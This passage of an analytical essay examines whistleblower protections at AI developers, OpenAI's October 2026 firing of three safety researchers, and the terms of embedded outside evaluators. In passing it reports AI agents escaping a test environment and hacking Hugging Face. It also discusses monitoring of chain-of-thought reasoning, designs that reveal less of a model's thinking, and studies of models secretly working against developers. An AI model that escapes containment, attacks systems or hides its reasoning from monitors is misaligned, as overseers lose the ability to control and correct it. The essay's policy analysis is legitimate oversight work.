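She would still be safer sending her conclusions and a description of the test than the model's design. SB 53 doesn't repeat section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, but the federal trade secret immunity covers only suspected violations of law. If she believed the danger was lawful and gave the Attorney General details of how the model worked, the company might sue her under federal law. The federal bill doesn't clearly solve this problem, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information.

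An employee in a developer's Dublin office who objected to a model's release would argue that it breached the developer's duty to reduce systemic risks. She could report this to the AI Office, and perhaps to the press if she had reasonable grounds to think the public was in imminent danger. If she instead worked for an independent testing organisation in California, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would stop the developer from cutting off her access.

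## Reporting inside AI developers and talking to outside evaluators

Some AI developers have started letting outside evaluators into their offices, so staff can now talk to them as well as to a manager or a hotline. SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating what they had told outsiders. Both sides have described the case publicly, and their accounts agree on the dates but differ on almost everything else.

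### Hotlines and embedded evaluators

OpenAI responded to the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by saying that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company. California now requires large developers to have a reporting channel, but it doesn't have to reach anyone outside the company.

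The three researchers seem to have raised most of their concerns under their own names, in meetings, written proposals and the company's messaging system. Few of the whistleblowers in the False Claims Act cases used a hotline either. People who want to change a policy usually need to argue for the change, which is hard to do anonymously.

Outside researchers have tested AI models for years, but each test is usually short and their access limited. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, sees internal records and may be able to talk to staff. Support for embedding evaluators grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Sam Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators "employee-like access".

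Access to staff matters because outside evaluators can rarely understand a company's records without explanation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). For instance, an engineer might tell an evaluator that the most worrying test results are in a different folder.

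### How a leak inquiry reached three safety researchers

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. The most detailed account of their dismissal is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, republished by the *Hindustan Times* as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Many current models write out their reasoning on a scratchpad, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it, which gives them some chance of catching a model that is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak, who later joined OpenAI, led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

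In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen or so members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

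Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had agreed to let METR look into the attack, and METR hired him to help read the agents' logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak, whom OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, complained internally that METR would see too little. He exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

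On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

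They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters. METR has since hired him.

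### The two accounts

OpenAI's research leaders published their account on 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the decisions had anything to do with safety concerns, praised the three for challenging ideas, and said the company didn't normally discuss individual employment matters.

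KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct". It has not publicly identified any document, date or recipient.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. It didn't say which communication it objected to, and he points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The letter that the three published says he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them (Associated Press, 2026).

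Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access for her work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and opened a sensitive message by mistake in September because she still had access. She says she reported this immediately and told nobody what was in the message. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company "didn't have a problem with the access itself". That could mean OpenAI objects to something Wang did with the email, or that it fired her for another reason.

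The three addressed their letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. They urged the company to keep its promise about outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep letting its researchers talk to outside researchers, and set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. They asked for nothing for themselves. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. This makes it harder to argue that the company fired the three for holding these opinions, although it is easy to agree with such general requests.

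### What the disappearing messages show

In the original *Journal* report, Balesni and Korbak said that OpenAI's leaders had cited disappearing messages as one reason for firing them. Wang's explanation concerns an email inbox. The company said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that Signal wasn't the sole reason for the firings. Many people who learned of the case later in October heard the broader claim that OpenAI had fired the researchers for using disappearing messages. The Hans India's headline, for example, was *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

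An investigator looking for a leak has good reason to be suspicious when the relevant messages were automatically deleted, but the deletion doesn't show what they contained. Korbak calls the auto-delete setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and someone who routinely discusses sensitive work might use it either to protect his employer's information or to hide a leak.

It suggests that OpenAI's case may depend partly on messages nobody can now read. The company may have other evidence, as its repeated statements that the misconduct went further imply.

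### Retaliation or discipline?

Neither side disputes that there was a leak inquiry, that the three had raised safety concerns for months, or that Korbak's work involved METR. They dispute whether any of the three shared confidential information with someone who wasn't entitled to it, and whether their advocacy influenced the decision to fire them. These are separate questions, because an employee can break a rule and still be fired mainly because her managers were tired of her complaints.

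The argument that the firings were retaliation rests partly on who the three researchers were. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes an observer who credited them with central roles in OpenAI's most important recent safety efforts, including the METR investigation and the push to keep models monitorable. Firing all three at once would be a strange coincidence if the company had chosen people at random.

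But it was looking for whoever had leaked details of a model's design, and it suspected Greenblatt of passing them on. That made the people who worked with him obvious suspects, and they worked with him because they were interested in safety. Either an honest leak inquiry or a manager who saw a chance to get rid of them could have singled out the same three people.

How OpenAI treated other people would be better evidence. Security staff interviewed others besides these three. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders, or opened email they shouldn't have, and kept their jobs, the policy explanation would look weak. It would look much stronger if OpenAI had previously fired people with no record of dissent for similar conduct.

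Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and OpenAI should have a record of that permission and its limits. If the limits were clear and he exceeded them, the company has a good case. If nobody had told staff which topics they could discuss with METR or which apps they could use, it is harder to describe their conduct as violating "clear policies". In Wang's case, the email system's logs and her request to remove her access could establish how often she opened the inbox and whether she had tried to give up that access.

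OpenAI's internal messages could show when and why managers first discussed dismissal. A discussion that began before The Information published its story would be particularly damaging.

OpenAI's public silence is easier to explain than its silence toward the researchers. Employers often have legal and ethical reasons not to publish accusations against named people. But Balesni invited OpenAI to send the three of them its specific concerns in writing, which would have disclosed nothing to anyone else. The *Journal* reported that all three said they had never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. Perhaps OpenAI's lawyers expected a lawsuit and advised it to write nothing down. The refusal still counts somewhat against the company, because people can't rebut an accusation without knowing the specifics.

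Supporters of the researchers also point to the timing. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not a neutral source. The timing makes the company look inconsistent, but the leak investigation, which had begun earlier, explains the timing just as well.

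Under the test from Lawson's case against PPG, a court would not have to choose a single reason. But the researchers would have difficulty showing that their reports were protected. Balesni went to a board member and a senior executive, who are probably suitable recipients under SB 53. However, a proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs is more like the official's complaint that her agency isn't doing enough than a warning about a particular reactor. Conversations with Greenblatt would not count as protected reports, because neither he nor METR was on the law's list of recipients.

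None of the three appears to have sued by the end of November 2026, but some relevant documents might emerge through another lawsuit. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on an internal culture that put growth above safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI may have to hand over records about how it treated internal warnings, though the lawsuit is about the attack and might never address the dismissals.

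### The rules for talking to evaluators

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But on 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms still make it difficult for an employee to tell an evaluator something the company would rather keep quiet.

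Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI pre-approves the employees they can speak to. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but must do so through OpenAI.

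*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes another rule restricting what Apollo can publish. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an approved engineer says that her team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, it can't publish what she said. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

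This rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong, and an evaluator who publishes office rumours will soon lose the trust of both the company and the evaluator's own readers. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But an engineer deciding whether to speak will realise that her employer knows she is on the list, and that it will probably guess who said what when it receives the request for confirmation. Homewood and colleagues recommended private interviews because staff might otherwise censor themselves.

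The evaluators also have no access to Slack, where much of the company's daily discussion happens. According to Von Arx, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Transluce can speak to researchers OpenAI has approved, but its first assessment lasts only six weeks, and it can't make public its results on models that remain internal. OpenAI replied that it expects its relationships with the evaluators to deepen and that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluation.

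Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't control so much of an investigation into itself. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. The article adds that the earlier Hugging Face team had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. The team still produced a report that alarmed much of the industry, so restricted access has some value.

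Anthropic's arrangement with the outside evaluator METR is more generous. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, because it can't safely publish everything relevant to risk. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

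Anthropic has also told its staff to share information with METR, except for categories such as customers' data, legally privileged documents and the internal design of its models. An instruction like this could matter more to a nervous employee than any promise not to retaliate, because it makes talking to METR part of her ordinary work. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, has much less access than METR and needs approval to publish.

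Reuters reported that both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic softened its position during the talks. METR had asked developers in general to allow private interviews with staff. Neither arrangement has lasted long enough to show whether employees will be candid. Wang worries that OpenAI employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise concerns. Both have an interest in saying so, but some people at OpenAI have probably become more careful.

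### Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and the January dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two safety researchers on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites The Information's report that the stated reason was "allegedly leaking information".

Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones, from stealing its model weights and other secrets. As *OpenAI #8* recounts, he sent it to the board after a major security incident, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later said it fired him for sharing a brainstorming document with three outside researchers about six months earlier. He considered the document harmless. He also says the company told him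 that the security memo was why it fired him rather than just warning him.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, both explanations were true. He had made a disclosure that the company considered unauthorised, and his complaint to the board led to dismissal rather than a warning. California's contributing-factor test was designed for this combination. Much less is public about Izmailov. The same commentary found no denials from OpenAI, but companies often leave such accusations unanswered.

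In both sets of dismissals, OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing information with researchers outside the company, not with a competitor or a foreign government, and the accused denied sharing anything sensitive. Unlike Balesni and Korbak, however, Aschenbrenner could name the document that OpenAI objected to. His account looks worse for the company partly because he knew enough about the accusation to dispute it.

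OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026 is a useful comparison because it involved no leak. She had objected to a product launch, and OpenAI says she discriminated against a colleague, which she denies. The public evidence doesn't show which was the reason for the firing. The case is relevant to dissent only if it was her objection, which would mean OpenAI punished an opinion expressed inside the company.

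### Dissent the companies tolerated

These cases alone give a misleading picture of the industry. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Wang, one of the signatories, counted 1,385 others and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier companies. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later endorsed the idea of pacing.

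Employees also voiced concerns on social media. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but "very happy" that it allowed him to say so. Most employers in other industries would probably not tolerate such public statements.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a widely shared warning that some of the people building AI saw a real chance that it would kill everyone. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him a few days earlier. He combined exit with voice, in Hirschman's terms, so his case can't show how Anthropic would have treated him if he had stayed. It does show that an evaluator's report on one developer can affect a researcher at another company. Coxon learned about the attack in such detail because OpenAI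 had let outsiders examine its records and publish what they found.

### Free opinions and guarded information

AI companies may let staff voice nearly any opinion as long as they don't reveal confidential information, which would explain most of these cases. Joshua Achiam described OpenAI in much this way in 2024. Tolerance for dissent and strict secrecy may support each other. Managers who trust employees to keep secrets can let them argue with less risk of leaks, and a reputation for open debate helps recruit researchers who worry about safety.

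| | What staff said or allegedly shared | Who received it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Pacing the Frontier", 2026** | Opinion | The public | Two chief executives endorsed the idea |
| **Balesni's and Korbak's posts, 2026** | Opinion | The public | Both kept their jobs until the leak inquiry |
| **Coxon, 2026** | Opinion | The public | Resigned |
| **Aschenbrenner, 2024** | Security memo | The board | Warning |
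| **Aschenbrenner, 2024** | Brainstorming document | Outside researchers | Dismissal |
| **Balesni and Korbak, 2026** | Unspecified sensitive information (they deny it) | An outside researcher | Dismissal |
| **OpenAI executive, January 2026** | Objection to a launch | Colleagues | Dismissal, for alleged discrimination |

The memo to the board fits badly. A board is entitled to know about its own company's security, so the personnel department wasn't protecting a secret from an outsider. The January case may not fit either, depending on whose account is true. Wang isn't in the table because nobody has publicly accused her of passing the executive's email to anyone.

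The pattern would also look much the same if OpenAI did punish people for their opinions. A company that wanted to fire a critic would need a respectable reason, and a breach of confidentiality is one of the easiest to find. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, and under a broad policy nearly all of them will have said something that could count as a breach. The company could then apply the rule strictly to its critics and leniently to everyone else. Comparing how it treated critics and other employees would help show whether it did.

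Some of the tolerated dissent was also easy to tolerate. "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to slow the whole industry and accused no particular company of wrongdoing, so an executive can publicly agree with it without immediately changing anything.

The distinction between opinions and information matters most when an outsider wants to check whether an opinion is right. "Our models are becoming hard to monitor" is an opinion that anyone at OpenAI could apparently post on X. To back it up, an employee might have to explain how a new model reasons, which is exactly what the company's leak investigators were trying to protect. In Goffman's terms, the model's design is a strategic secret because competitors would like to copy it, and it may also be a dark secret if it makes the model less safe than the company suggests. The source who told Reuters about past negotiations also said that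 the information companies most want to protect can be what evaluators need to judge a risk.

Anthropic's more generous agreement doesn't remove this problem, because it also keeps model architecture from METR. The company says these details carry a high risk of leaking, and its concern is reasonable because a competitor could use them immediately. METR can still learn a good deal by testing the models and reading their scratchpads. But if a new design makes the scratchpads less informative, METR will most need an explanation from the employees who understand that design, and the agreement doesn't let them give one.
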